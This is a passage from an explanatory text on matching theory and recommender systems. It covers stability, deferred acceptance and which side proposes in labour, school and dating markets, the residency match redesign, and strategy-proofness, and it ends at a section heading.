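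The London and Cambridge schemes were also unstable, but they survived. London gave 20 points for a first choice, 14 for a second, 9 for a third and 5 for a fourth, then chose the matching with the highest total. This could separate two people who had ranked each other first if doing so helped others enough, which made private agreements unreliable. Each scheme also served the graduates of a single medical school, and one organiser said that refusing a post "would be considered pretty bad form". Khormali and Pesavento describe a similar exception in American sororities. An older procedure that did not guarantee stability rarely failed over 21 recruitment cycles, because so many students listed just one sorority.

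Both stable schemes in Roth's sample survived, as did two of the five unstable ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because if four of the seven schemes had survived at random, both stable ones would have been among them two times in seven. The way the Newcastle and Birmingham schemes collapsed is stronger evidence, because people there did what the argument predicts. Newcastle also had 202 posts and at most 130 local graduates a year, so consultants in outlying hospitals were in a hurry to hire regardless of the scheme's instability. But Cardiff regularly had more posts than local graduates too, and its stable scheme lasted.

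The British schemes also show that deals between pairs matter more than deals among larger groups. Because each doctor needed two posts, several doctors and consultants could sometimes all gain by rearranging a stable matching among themselves, yet the Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes survived. A swap among four or more people is harder to arrange than a deal between two, because somebody has to discover that it exists and persuade everyone to join.

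### A laboratory test

Edinburgh and Newcastle differ in more than their matching rules, so Kagel and Roth (2000), in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, compared the rules in a laboratory. Each session had twelve people, six playing firms and six playing workers. Half of each side were "high productivity", worth about $15 to whoever matched with them, and the other half were worth about $5. Individual differences of a dollar or less gave everyone a strict ranking.

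Each market lasted three periods. Matching in the first period cost each partner $2, matching in the second cost $1, and matching in the third was free. A firm could make only one offer per period. If two firms pursued the same worker in the last period, at least one would hire nobody, so waiting was risky. After participants had played ten markets, a clearinghouse handled matching in the third period for another fifteen. It used the Newcastle rule in three sessions and deferred acceptance in the other three, with identical instructions.

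Without a clearinghouse, the market unravelled, and the total cost of early matches rose from $5.46 per market in the first five markets to $7.74 in the next five. By the last five markets with a clearinghouse, it had fallen to $1.74 under deferred acceptance but was still $6.14 under the Newcastle rule. Deferred acceptance also cut the number of blocking pairs per market from 2.9 to one, while the Newcastle rule left it at about three.

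After the clearinghouse opened, high-productivity firms and workers at first kept trying to match early, and some had to use the clearinghouse only because they had failed. Under deferred acceptance, those participants did well, and workers started to turn down early offers. Under the Newcastle rule, some ended up with low-productivity partners and had good reason to match earlier the next time.

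In separate sessions, Kagel and Roth cut the value of a match between two high-productivity partners by $5, so a high-productivity participant who got a low-productivity partner lost about $5 instead of $10. The difference between the two rules largely disappeared, and matches did not move significantly earlier under the Newcastle rule or later under deferred acceptance. An unstable rule therefore does the most damage when a bad match costs much more than matching early.

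Stability does not guarantee that a clearinghouse will survive either. Kagel and Roth note that Vancouver law firms left a stable clearinghouse in 1995 and the dental specialty of periodontics left another in 1997.

### Blocking pairs on a recommender

In a recommender system, a blocking pair can be a consumer and a provider who would choose each other but never see each other. It can also be two parties who meet on the site and then do business outside it.

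Pairs who never meet pose little danger to the operator. Applicants and hospitals in the residency match have usually interviewed each other, so they know what they are missing. But a bookkeeper on a site with half a million vacancies may never hear of the clinic that would have been ideal. Both lose a good match, but neither knows it, so neither will complain or contact the other. The argument from collapse assumes that pairs know what they are missing, so it gives the operator no reason to help these two, and if the operator should help them anyway, it is because their interests count.

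People can usually find stable matches on their own when they know everyone's payoffs. In *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching*, Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2024) put eight people on each side of a market and showed everyone the payoff from every possible pair. Participants could make an offer to anyone on the other side and drop a partner for a better one. The market closed after 30 seconds without a new offer. Of 85 markets, 88% ended in a stable matching, after an average of 46 offers and less than two minutes. Such markets can in theory cycle forever, with each new couple creating another blocking pair, but the participants mostly avoided this. However, users of a job or dating site lack the information these participants had, and Echenique and colleagues cite other experiments in which hidden preferences or costly offers made stability harder to reach.

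Stability also depends on who decides which people meet. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models negotiate on behalf of five job seekers and five companies, as well as in two school markets, with 100 trials of each setting. When agents met at random in each round, no more than 60% of outcomes were stable in any setting. When the applicants' agents chose whom to approach, most settings still fell below 70%, but a few reached 99% or 100%. Under deferred acceptance, at least 86% of outcomes were stable in every setting. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may negotiate better. Still, a feed that picks each user's contacts limits users in much the same way as random meetings limited the agents.

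### Dealing off the platform

Once two people have met through a site, they may arrange later transactions without it. Suppose a site takes 30% of a $100 cleaning. The cleaner and the customer can split that $30 if they arrange the next visit by phone. They form a blocking pair in a broad sense, since both prefer a private deal to the one on the site. But they already have the partner they want, so a better matching would not keep them on the site. The operator has to charge less or offer something they cannot get on their own.

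Disintermediation, in which people who meet on a platform take their business off it, is hard to observe because they hide it. *Trust and Disintermediation* (Gu and Zhu, 2021) reports a randomised trial on a freelance marketplace in which some clients saw an additional score showing how satisfied earlier clients had been. These clients hired more high-quality freelancers, but when trust was high enough, more of the work also seemed to move off the site, which offset the gain in revenue. The trial measured this by counting phrases in chats such as "avoid fees" and "my phone number", which are better evidence of an intention to leave than of a completed deal.

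*Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2024) studies what happened after China blocked Skype in 2017, which made it harder for American clients to call mainland freelancers outside the site. *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform* (Astashkina, Bray and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from an earlier version of the study. Signs of off-platform dealing fell by 18.7% relative to similar freelancers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and charges on the site were 33.6% higher. Gu's 2021 working paper found a larger effect for jobs that needed a lot of communication. The second premise therefore depends partly on technology.

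The evidence from home cleaning is conflicting. Astashkina and colleagues describe a study of a European site where about 66% of customers left after a typical cleaning but 74% left after their cleaner's last one. By the study's estimate, the site would have had 24% more cleanings if nobody had arranged cleanings privately. But customers might have left for other reasons when their cleaner did.

Astashkina and colleagues looked for the private visits directly. Their data came from a site with 5,391 cleaners, 95,633 homes and commissions of 20% to 40%, in a large city in a post-Soviet state. The site's app recorded how far each cleaner was from every home they had cleaned. If cleaners were returning in secret, the app should have recorded them near old customers' homes after the last official booking. It recorded them there even less often than on their ordinary days off. The researchers conclude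 that at most one relationship in 83 moved off the site, assuming that the app was running during at least a tenth of any secret cleanings.

One likely reason is that few relationships formed, since 90% of cleaners and homes met only once. Customers may also have valued the site's protection when letting strangers into their homes, so a pair can stay even when it has the means and a financial motive to leave.

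Operators can make staying more attractive. The American Marketing Association's *Platform Exploitation When Service Agents Defect with Customers from Online Service Platforms* (2021) recommends lowering a contractor's fee as they do more jobs, for example from 30% to 20% after ten. It found that contractors were then more likely to keep later jobs on the site.

### Where stability has force

The argument from collapse works best when places are limited, both parties must agree, and they can reach each other outside the system. Jobs usually meet all three conditions, and freelance work and room rentals are similar once the parties have met.

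A pupil and a head teacher usually cannot arrange a state school place privately, so an unstable assignment may last for decades. A pupil who has priority over someone admitted to a school the pupil prefers can still complain that the assignment is unfair, but that complaint does not threaten the system.

Stability adds little to listeners' preferences when the items are songs, because the musician has already agreed to let everyone play them and no listener has to displace another. In the stable outcome, each listener gets their favourites, as many as they have time for. This doesn't help the operator decide how to share exposure between a star and a beginner, because a musician whom nobody would choose is never part of a blocking pair.

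### The price in matches

Where stability does matter, it can leave more people without a partner. Suppose a site has introduced one job seeker only to a bakery and another to both the bakery and a café. The second seeker and the bakery are each other's first choice. The only stable matching pairs them, leaving the first seeker without a job and the café without a worker. Sending the first seeker to the bakery and the second to the café would fill both posts, but the second seeker and the bakery would then be a blocking pair.

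Aguiar and Hong (2026), in *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching*, work out how large this loss is in a random market with n people on each side. An opportunity is a pair of people who could match and would both rather do so than stay alone. Each possible pair is an opportunity with probability d/n, independently of the others, so everyone has d opportunities on average. Each person ranks their opportunities at random. Aguiar and Hong compare a stable matching with a maximum matching, which pairs as many people as possible, on the same opportunities.

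In a large market, the chance that a person has no opportunities is e^(−d). When d is large, nearly everyone else can get a partner, so the maximum matching leaves a share of about e^(−d) unmatched.

In a stable matching, an opportunity is useful only if the other party is willing, meaning they cannot get anyone they prefer. Let p be the chance that a given partner is willing. A person has t = dp willing partners on average, and the chance of having none, and so staying unmatched, is e^(−t).

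The value of p depends on competition. Take an employer and a seeker who stands a fraction u of the way down the employer's ranking. The employer has, on average, tu willing seekers whom it prefers, and the chance that it has none is e^(−tu). Averaging over all positions u from 0 to 1 gives

p = (1 − e^(−t)) / t

and since p = t/d,

t² = d(1 − e^(−t)).

For large d, the bracket is close to 1, so t is close to √d. For example, someone with 100 opportunities has only about ten willing partners. The unmatched share, e^(−t), is therefore about e^(−√d).

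A stable matching covers 99% of people when e^(−t) = 0.01, which requires about 4.6 willing partners per person. Getting that many takes 4.6²/0.99, or about 21, opportunities, while the maximum matching requires only about 5.

| Share matched | Opportunities needed, stable | Opportunities needed, maximum (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.89 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 21.42 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 47.76 | 6.91 |

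No other stable rule would do better, because every stable matching given the same opportunities leaves the same people unmatched, whichever side proposes. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, though. Real job sites have popular participants, shared tastes, sides of unequal size and people who leave, and Aguiar and Hong point out that all of these would change the figures.

Unlike a clearinghouse, the operator of a recommender can choose what people see. If it showed the second seeker only the café, both posts could fill and nobody would object. But the second seeker and the bakery would each do worse than they could have, and the extra match would depend on keeping them unaware of each other. An operator that aims only to maximize the number of matches therefore has a reason to hide good options from people.

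A site can also look for more useful introductions. Deferred acceptance never uses most of the possible pairs, so Aguiar and Hong consider a site that reveals only the next employer each seeker would propose to. With random preferences and 1,000 people on each side, this produces a complete stable matching after an average of fewer than eight proposals per seeker. Independent random introductions would take roughly 48 per person. The comparison assumes that the site always knows each seeker's next-best choice and leaves out the effort of learning it.

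### Speed dating

Aguiar and Hong also measured the loss with real preferences, using records from 21 speed-dating events. After each short date, the two people rated each other and said whether they wanted to meet again. The data covered 4,011 pairs, and in 686 of them both people wanted to meet again.

For each event, Aguiar and Hong ran deferred acceptance with the men proposing and kept only the pairs its proposals reached. They then drew the same number of pairs at random, 1,000 times, and computed a stable matching and a maximum matching on each draw. They did this once counting only mutual yeses as opportunities and once counting all pairs who had met. The percentages are shares of the smaller side of each event.

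| Opportunities | Number per man | Pairs on the proposal path, stable | Random pairs, stable | Random pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 1.14 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Everyone who met | 3.65 | 100% | 85.9% | 95.3% |

On the random pairs, requiring stability reduced the share of people matched by about 5 percentage points when both had to say yes, and by about 9 when any two people who had been on a date could be matched. In the second case, the loss was largest when people had a moderate number of opportunities, and it disappeared when everyone could match with anyone they had met. When both had to say yes, the loss kept growing as opportunities increased. With all mutual yeses available, a stable matching covered 60.8% of the smaller side and a maximum matching covered 73.8%.

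The proposal path did nearly 10 points better than random pairs among mutual yeses, but no real site could have followed it, because it uses ratings that people gave only after meeting. Part of its advantage came from giving some men more opportunities than others. When each man's number of opportunities was held fixed, the advantage fell to 3.4 points.

These calculations reuse recorded answers, so they assume that people would have given the same ratings if they had met fewer partners or in a different order. Aguiar and Hong checked for an effect of order. Between the first and the last date, the share of yeses fell by 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and ratings fell by 0.15 on a ten-point scale. These averages cannot show how any particular pair would have reacted in another order. The calculations also allow each person only one partner, while someone at a real event can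 go on several second dates. The loss from stability would be smaller if a match did not rule out others.

Each man had about 12.6 dates with usable answers, but on only 2.2 of them did both people want to meet again. At that rate, getting the 21 opportunities in the model would take more than 120 meetings. A recommender would have to display even more profiles, since most profiles do not lead to a meeting.

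### Keeping old applications

If opportunities are this hard to create, a site should avoid wasting them. Ordinary deferred acceptance can discard rejected proposals because the offer an employer holds only ever improves. That isn't guaranteed when a site's recommendations change, so the site has to keep them. Suppose two nurses both prefer a hospital to a clinic. The hospital prefers the second nurse and the clinic prefers the first, so each employer gets the nurse it prefers. Then the hospital stops being available to the second nurse, who applies to the clinic. If the site has kept the first nurse's rejected application to the hospital, and the hospital is open to that nurse again, it can move the first nurse there and give the clinic job to the second. If it has deleted the application, the second nurse has no job until the site asks the first to apply to the hospital again.

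Aguiar and Hong propose a version of deferred acceptance that stores applications and reuses them when the pair becomes eligible. They prove that it always stops at a stable matching among the pairs still under consideration. However, someone may have a better partner whom the site has never shown them.

In Chile's school admissions, a family's old ranking can still get their child a place later. Families rank schools once, and the system keeps those rankings for a second round, when places come free. In 2024, 117,409 applicants went into that round, and 9,502 of them (8.1%) accepted a better-ranked school or a first placement without submitting a new list. That total is made up of 7,298 of the 82,965 who already had a place and were waiting for a better one, and 2,204 of the 34,444 who had none. Among those with a place, 6.2% of applicants waiting for one better school moved up, compared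 with 17.7% of those waiting for five or more.

Aguiar and Hong do not claim that keeping the rankings caused all these gains. They cannot tell from the records how many families would have got the same places by applying again, and families who list many schools may differ from those who list few. Chile also did not use their new procedure. The lists were short, averaging about three schools, while the typical applicant had 29 schools with suitable vacancies within five kilometres. Some families may have rejected the other schools or never heard of them.

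## Which side gets its best stable outcome

The chain market has only one stable matching, so an operator that wants stability has nothing left to choose there. Other markets have several, and these can treat the two sides very differently. Take a market where each seeker's favourite employer likes that seeker least, and call it the cyclic market:

| Seeker | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
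| a | X, Y, Z | X | b, c, a |
| b | Y, Z, X | Y | c, a, b |
| c | Z, X, Y | Z | a, b, c |

There are six ways to give everyone a partner, and three of them are stable:

| Matching | Seekers get | Employers get |
|---|---|---|
| a–X, b–Y, c–Z | First choice | Last choice |
| a–Y, b–Z, c–X | Second choice | Second choice |
| a–Z, b–X, c–Y | Last choice | First choice |

The matching a–X, b–Y, c–Z is stable because no seeker wants to move. The matching a–Z, b–X, c–Y is also stable, because no employer wants to move. The compromise between them is stable too. In it, a would rather work for X, but X has c and prefers c to a. Similarly, b would rather work for Y and c for Z, but both employers prefer the seekers they have.

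When the seekers propose, each applies to a different employer, so deferred acceptance stops after one round with every seeker in their favourite job. When the employers propose, it also stops after one round, but every employer gets its favourite seeker.

### The proposing side's advantage

A seeker and an employer are stable partners if at least one stable matching pairs them. Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance gives everyone on the proposing side their best stable partner.

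To see why, suppose the seekers propose and some employer rejects one of its stable partners. In the first such rejection, X rejects a because it prefers b. None of b's stable partners has rejected b yet, and b proposes in order of preference, so b likes X better than any other stable partner. In a stable matching that pairs a with X, b therefore has a partner they like less than X, or none at all. Since X also prefers b to a, b and X are a blocking pair, which a stable matching cannot have, so no employer ever rejects a stable partner.

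The side that doesn't propose gets its worst stable partners. Suppose seeker a is matched with employer X when the seekers propose. In any stable matching where X has someone else, a is worse off, because X was the best a could get in any stable matching. If X also preferred a to its new partner, the two would block that matching, so X must prefer the new partner. The same argument works for any two stable matchings. If a seeker prefers their job in one, the employer offering that job prefers the other.

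The same stable matching is best for every seeker, however many stable matchings there are. Their number can grow exponentially with the size of the market, as Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025) note in *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*. If every seeker takes the better of their partners in two stable matchings, the result is also stable, and every employer gets the worse of its two.

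### Compromise matchings

An operator that does not want to favour either side can look for a stable matching in the middle, such as the median stable matching. To find it, the operator lists each participant's partners across all the stable matchings, from best to worst, counting a partner once for every matching that pairs the two. Each participant then gets the partner in the middle of their list. If the number of stable matchings is odd, this always produces a stable matching. In the cyclic market, it gives everyone their second choice.

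The egalitarian stable matching has the lowest total of ranks, where a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2, and so on. Despite its name, it is not designed to treat people equally. In the cyclic market, three first choices and three last choices total 12, as do six second choices, so all three stable matchings tie. If a last choice counted as 4 instead of 3, the compromise with six second choices would have the lowest total, at 12 against 15 for the other two. The operator has to decide how bad a last choice is, which is the same problem of units that came up when adding the two sides' welfare.

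The operator could also toss a coin to decide which side proposes. Everyone in the cyclic market would then have an equal chance of getting their first choice or their last. This is fair to both sides, but a person who badly wants to avoid their last choice would prefer the compromise.

### The dispute over the residency match

In the mid-1990s, many American medical students came to believe that the residency match favoured hospitals. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, report that the controversy was clearest in an exchange in the journal *Academic Medicine*, to which Peranson contributed. The American Medical Student Association, Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group, and the student section of the American Medical Association then called for a new algorithm or more accurate advice to applicants. Medical schools reported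 that students were discussing how to game the system.

The students were largely right about how the algorithm worked. Programmes proposed in its main phase, which ignored complications such as couples. The algorithm then looked for blocking pairs and repaired them one at a time, and applicants sometimes proposed during these repairs.

In 1995, the NRMP's board commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants propose, and asked for a comparison with the old one. Roth and Peranson ran both on the lists submitted in five earlier years.

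| Year | Applicants | Applicants with a different result | Of these, better off under the new algorithm | Programmes | Programmes with a different result | Of these, better off under the old algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 3,170 | 20 | 12 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 3,622 | 15 | 15 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 3,662 | 23 | 11 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 3,745 | 15 | 14 |
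| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 3,758 | 19 | 9 |

Over the five years, changing which side proposed affected 91 of 111,026 applicants, fewer than one in a thousand, and about one programme in 200. Of the 91 applicants, 65 did better when applicants proposed and 26 did worse. In a simple market none would have done worse, but the theorem that guarantees this does not hold when there are couples and linked posts. The separate match for thoracic surgery had neither, and over five years changing the proposing side affected only four of its 883 applicants, all of whom did better when applicants proposed.

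Students still had a reason to care. Most of the 91 moved only one place on their list, but that could mean living in Seattle instead of Miami, while a programme might see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates. This argument and lobbying by student groups helped persuade the board, which voted unanimously for the new algorithm in 1997 and first used it in March 1998. Matches in other countries have since adopted it, according to *Research and Publications*, a page from National Matching Services, the company where Peranson worked.

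### Short lists

The figures may be flawed because they come from lists that people submitted under the old algorithm. If applicants and programmes were already gaming the match, their lists might have hidden other stable matchings. Roth and Peranson checked this by simulating markets in which they drew everyone's true preferences at random, and so knew them. With 1,000 applicants who could each interview for every post, more than 90% got a different post depending on which side proposed. With more than 10,000 applicants who each had 15 interviews, a realistic number for the residency match, fewer than 0.1% did. The real figures are therefore about what one would expect from honest lists.

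Immorlica and Mahdian (2005), in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, explain why short lists have this effect. They start from the matching that results when seekers propose, then test whether an employer has a better stable partner. The employer drops its current partner, who resumes proposing further down their list. This may displace another seeker, who then does the same. If the chain eventually brings the first employer a proposal it prefers, that employer has another stable partner. If the chain ends at an empty post, or with a seeker who has no one left to propose to, the employer has no other stable partner.

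In the cyclic market, the chain returns to X, the employer that starts it. X drops a, who takes b's job at Y. Then b takes c's job at Z, and c proposes to X, which prefers c to a. The result is the compromise matching. If X drops c as well, a second chain leads to the matching the employers like best.

In a large market with short lists, many posts stay empty and many seekers run out of employers to try. A chain of rejections is therefore far more likely to end at an empty post, or with a seeker who has no employers left, than to return to the employer that started it. Immorlica and Mahdian prove that when each seeker draws a list of k employers at random, the share of people with more than one stable partner falls towards zero as the market grows. This holds even if some employers are much more popular than others, and however employers rank the seekers.

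When all employers are equally popular, the expected number of employers with more than one stable partner is at most

e^(k+1) + k².

With three employers on each list, this is about 64, whether the market has a thousand seekers or a million. With 15, it is almost 9 million, far more than the number of people in the residency match. The best evidence for that match is therefore the comparison of actual lists and the simulations.

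Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, study markets where each participant on one side, such as a college, has many places to fill. They prove that, under some conditions, the share of participants who could gain by misreporting their preferences falls towards zero as the market grows.

### Unequal numbers

A chain can also end early because one side is larger than the other. In one example, a fourth employer, W, joins the cyclic market and will take any seeker. Seeker a ranks W second, after X, while b and c rank it last.

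If the seekers propose, they still get their first choices, and W hires nobody. But the compromise is now unstable, because a would leave Y for W. The matching that gives X, Y and Z their favourites is unstable for the same reason. Only the seekers' favourite matching is still stable, so they get it even if the employers propose. Seekers b and c benefit from W's arrival although they like W least, while X, Y and Z get their last choices.

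Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, show that this happens in large markets too. They simulated markets where each participant ranks everyone on the other side at random. Every market in the table has 1,000 seekers, and each employer has one post. A rank of 1 is a first choice.

| Employers | Seekers' average rank, seekers proposing | Seekers' average rank, employers proposing | Seekers with several stable partners |
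|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |
| 1,010 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.0% |

When there are as many employers as seekers, it matters a lot which side proposes. With one extra employer, seekers get about their seventh choice whichever side proposes, and with one employer too few, they do badly either way. In other simulations, making preferences more similar usually further reduced the number of people with several stable partners. If all seekers rank employers the same way, there is only one stable matching, in which the top-ranked employer gets its favourite seeker, the next gets its favourite among the rest, and so on.

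However, the sudden jump in the table occurs only when lists are long. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, find that a slight imbalance gives the smaller side a large advantage only when lists are longer than about (ln n)², where n is the number of people on one side. That is about 48 names when n is 1,000 and 117 when n is 50,000. With shorter lists of length d, people on both sides get about their √d-th choice on average, so with lists of 25 names they would get roughly their fifth choice.

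They also tested this on high school admissions in a large American city, with nearly 75,000 applicants and 73,000 places. They removed up to 20,000 applicants at random, or duplicated up to 20,000, and reran the assignment each time. The results changed gradually. Near the actual numbers, 1% more applicants reduced the share who got their first choice by about 1% of its value. Short lists and unequal numbers can therefore both make it unimportant which side proposes, but in real markets one extra participant is unlikely to greatly change everyone's prospects.

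### Posts that stay empty

After the 1996 residency match, 3,547 of 22,588 posts were still empty. The rural hospitals theorem implies that a different stable matching would not have sent more doctors to any rural hospital that the old algorithm left short. In every stable matching, the same applicants are without a post and the same posts are empty. A hospital that fills only some of its posts gets exactly the same doctors each time.

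The reasoning uses the opposition between the two sides. Suppose each employer has one post, and compare the matching that is best for seekers with any other stable matching:

1. Every seeker who has a job in the other matching also has one in the seekers' best matching, since they do at least as well there.
2. Every employer that hires someone in the seekers' best matching also hires someone in the other one, since the seekers' best matching is the worst for employers.
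3. The number of employed seekers always equals the number of filled posts. By step 1, the seekers' best matching has at least as many, and by step 2 it has at most as many. The two matchings therefore have the same number of jobs, and the same seekers and employers fill them.

For employers with several posts, the argument treats each post as a separate employer. It does not hold for couples, and in two of the five years that Roth and Peranson studied, changing the algorithm changed the number of matched applicants, by one each time.

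The chain market shows that letting employers propose may not help an unpopular employer. The market originally had one stable matching, a–Y, b–Z, c–X. If X opens a second post, there are two. If the seekers propose, X gets a and b, and Y gets c. If the employers propose, X gets b and c, and Y gets a. Z gets nobody in either case.

### What the operator can change instead

Z has other ways to fill its post. If Z raises its pay until b prefers it to X, b will work for Z in the only stable matching, and X will have an empty post. Closing X's second post would also send b back to Z. X's capacity matters just as much to b, who gets a first choice in every stable matching when X has two posts and a second choice when X has one.

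In a market where the stable matchings are nearly the same, decisions about who takes part and on what terms affect more people than the choice of which side proposes. Changing which side proposes gave about 20 applicants a year a different result in the residency match, while a change in residents' pay would affect nearly 20,000. If users of a job site would reach a stable matching whether seekers approach employers or employers approach seekers, the choice between the two may matter little. Which employers the site admits, how many posts they offer and on what terms matter more.

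Admitting more employers does not help every seeker, though. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a market with 30 workers and 40 firms, where all workers prefer any of the 20 top firms to any of the other 20. The top firms still have 30 workers to choose from. Only the 10 workers they don't hire can choose among firms, and those are the less popular ones. Adding another unpopular firm would not help the workers hired by top firms. A site that counts all its vacancies and concludes that seekers have the advantage may be wrong about the jobs most of them want.

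Information is what a recommender controls most directly. The rural hospitals theorem takes everyone's lists as given, but an employer on a job site may have no applicants because nobody has seen it. Aguiar and Hong suggest that the site look for a pair it has left out who would prefer each other to their current partners, add that pair to the possible matches, and compute the matching again. They prove that repeating this leads to a matching that is stable for the whole market, as long as the added pairs remain available. The method requires the site to know people's preferences well enough to spot such pairs.

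Much of the outcome can depend on who meets whom before matching begins. In the sorority recruitment that Khormali and Pesavento studied, every student visits all three chapters, but the chapters then issue invitations without regard to the students' preferences. By the last round, a student can visit at most two chapters, and deferred acceptance runs only at that point. A student whose favourite chapter drops her after the first round gains nothing from a final procedure that favours students.

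### Where the proposing side still matters

Ashlagi and colleagues cite studies that found essentially one stable matching in the residency match, Boston school choice, online dating and the Indian marriage market. In 2017, they knew of no evidence of a real market where the stable matchings differed widely. Their results suggest that such a market might arise mainly where the two sides are equal in number, people rank many potential partners, and tastes vary. A company that assigns 100 trainees to 100 mentors after everyone has met could satisfy all three conditions. In simulated markets of that size, 75% of people on one side have several stable partners.

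Directly opposed tastes have the same effect when the two sides are equal in number. Ashlagi and colleagues tested preferences like those in the cyclic market, where the more one person likes another, the less the other likes them back. They call this pattern somewhat unnatural, and they found that it produced a small set of stable matchings once the numbers were unequal.

A large market can also consist of many small ones. Suppose a thousand towns each have their own copy of the cyclic market, and nobody will work outside their own town. Each of the 3,000 seekers lists only three employers, yet all three are stable partners. Immorlica and Mahdian's result does not apply because it assumes that all seekers draw their lists from the same pool of employers. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (2025) also notes that local structure weakens the tendency towards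 a small set of stable matchings.

In such a market, what the site ranks by decides which side gets its best stable matching. If the site shows each seeker in the cyclic market only their favourite employer, a goes to X, b to Y and c to Z, which is the best stable matching for the seekers. If it shows each seeker the employer most eager to hire them, the employers get their best stable matching. Neither matching has a blocking pair, so checking for one won't show that the site favoured a side.

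Stable matchings differ little from one another, but most recommenders do not produce a stable matching, so their objectives can still matter. For example, the two French rankings of the same vacancies shared almost none of their top results. A site can also create local markets by repeatedly showing the same small group of seekers to the same few employers. Those seekers could then be in the position of a, b and c, even on a site with half a million vacancies.

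## Strategy-proofness and honest behaviour

The results so far assume that people's preferences are known. In practice, a clearinghouse has to ask for them and a recommender has to infer them from behaviour, so people may get a better result by hiding what they want. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

A weaker condition is that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains from lying as long as everyone else is honest. The cyclic market, where each seeker has a different favourite employer, can meet this condition without being strategy-proof if employers accept proposals for good instead of holding them. When all three seekers are honest, they all get their favourite job and have no reason to lie. But suppose b and c both list X first and Y second. X takes b, and in the next round a and c both apply to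 Y, which prefers c. Seeker a ends up with Z, but could have had Y by listing it first.

Another weaker condition is that honesty is nearly optimal in a large market, as in Kojima and Pathak. An applicant still cannot rule out being one of the few who could gain by lying. Under a strategy-proof rule, they can be honest without knowing anything about the market or the other applicants.

### Why proposers can be honest

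Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981. The main reason is that a failed proposal does not hurt the proposer's later ones, because an employer considers a late proposal on equal terms with the one it already holds. In the chain market, a applies to Y only in the second round, after X rejects a, and still displaces c.

This does not rule out every lie, because a false list could change the sequence of rejections. A full proof can use the rural hospitals theorem, under which the same people go without a job in every stable matching. Suppose a seeker could get employer E with a false list, but would get a worse employer, or none, with an honest one.

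1. The seeker could then also get E by listing only E. The matching that the false list produced is still stable with this shorter list. The seeker has a job in one stable matching and therefore in all of them, and E is the only job on the list.
2. Now cut the honest list off just below E. With the full honest list, every employer down to and including E rejected the seeker. With the shortened list the same rejections occur, and the seeker ends up without a job.
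3. This second outcome stays stable if the seeker lists only E, because removing employers from a jobless seeker's list cannot create a blocking pair. The seeker is therefore jobless in a stable matching for the list "only E". By step 1, they have a job in all such matchings. This is a contradiction, so the false list cannot exist.

In the chain market, b gets Z but would prefer X. If b lists only X, X still drops b when c applies, and b ends up with no job.

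The result means that proposers can't lose out by being honest, but they may still lie as a favour. Hosseini and colleagues study accomplices, who misreport to help someone on the other side without ending up worse off themselves. Suppose seeker a's favourite is X and seeker b's is Y, while X prefers b and Y prefers a. If the seekers propose, both get their favourite. A third seeker, c, wants Z and can have it, but applies to X first as a favour. X likes c better than a, so it rejects a, who goes to Y. Y drops b, who goes to X. X then drops c, who gets Z. X and Y now have their favourite seekers, and a and b have their second choices. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when accomplices respond to one another in this way, there is always an equilibrium with a stable outcome, though there can be unstable equilibria too.

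### No stable rule is safe for both sides

Roth proved in 1982 that no rule can always produce a stable matching and also be strategy-proof for everyone. The market of a, b, X and Y, without the third seeker, is enough to prove it:

| Participant | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Seeker a | X, Y |
| Seeker b | Y, X |
| Employer X | b, a |
| Employer Y | a, b |

There are two stable matchings. The seekers get their favourites in a–X, b–Y, and the employers get theirs in a–Y, b–X. A stable rule has to pick one of these matchings.

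Suppose the rule picks a–X, b–Y. X can then claim that it would accept only b, which makes a–Y, b–X the only stable matching. X can no longer be matched with a, and if a had no job, a and Y would form a blocking pair, because Y likes a best. The rule must therefore give X its favourite, so X gains by lying. If the rule picks a–Y, b–X instead, a can claim to want only X, and by the same reasoning, the rule must give a their favourite job.

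Tossing a coin between the two matchings does not help, because any of the four participants could turn an even chance of getting their favourite into a certainty by listing nobody else.

The theorem implies that someone can gain from a false ranking in some markets, but the previous section showed that such markets may be rare. When each employer has one post, an employer can gain this way only if it has more than one stable partner, and few do when lists are short or the two sides differ in size. Such gains are harder to rule out for employers with several posts. As Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) note in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, no stable rule is strategy-proof for schools that admit many pupils, so schools could still sometimes gain from a false ranking even if they were the side that proposed.

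The problem disappears if one side has nothing to report. The district set Boston's school priorities, so only families could lie. In *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences*, Kawase and Sato (2026) consider workers and firms where the firms' preferences are public and either side may have ties. Breaking ties at random before running deferred acceptance can give two firms each other's ideal worker even though the workers would not mind swapping. Correcting this afterwards can give workers a reason to lie. For a broad class of firm preferences, Kawase and Sato's procedure produces an outcome that is stable and Pareto efficient for the two sides together, and no group of workers can misreport so that all of them gain.

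### Boston's old rule

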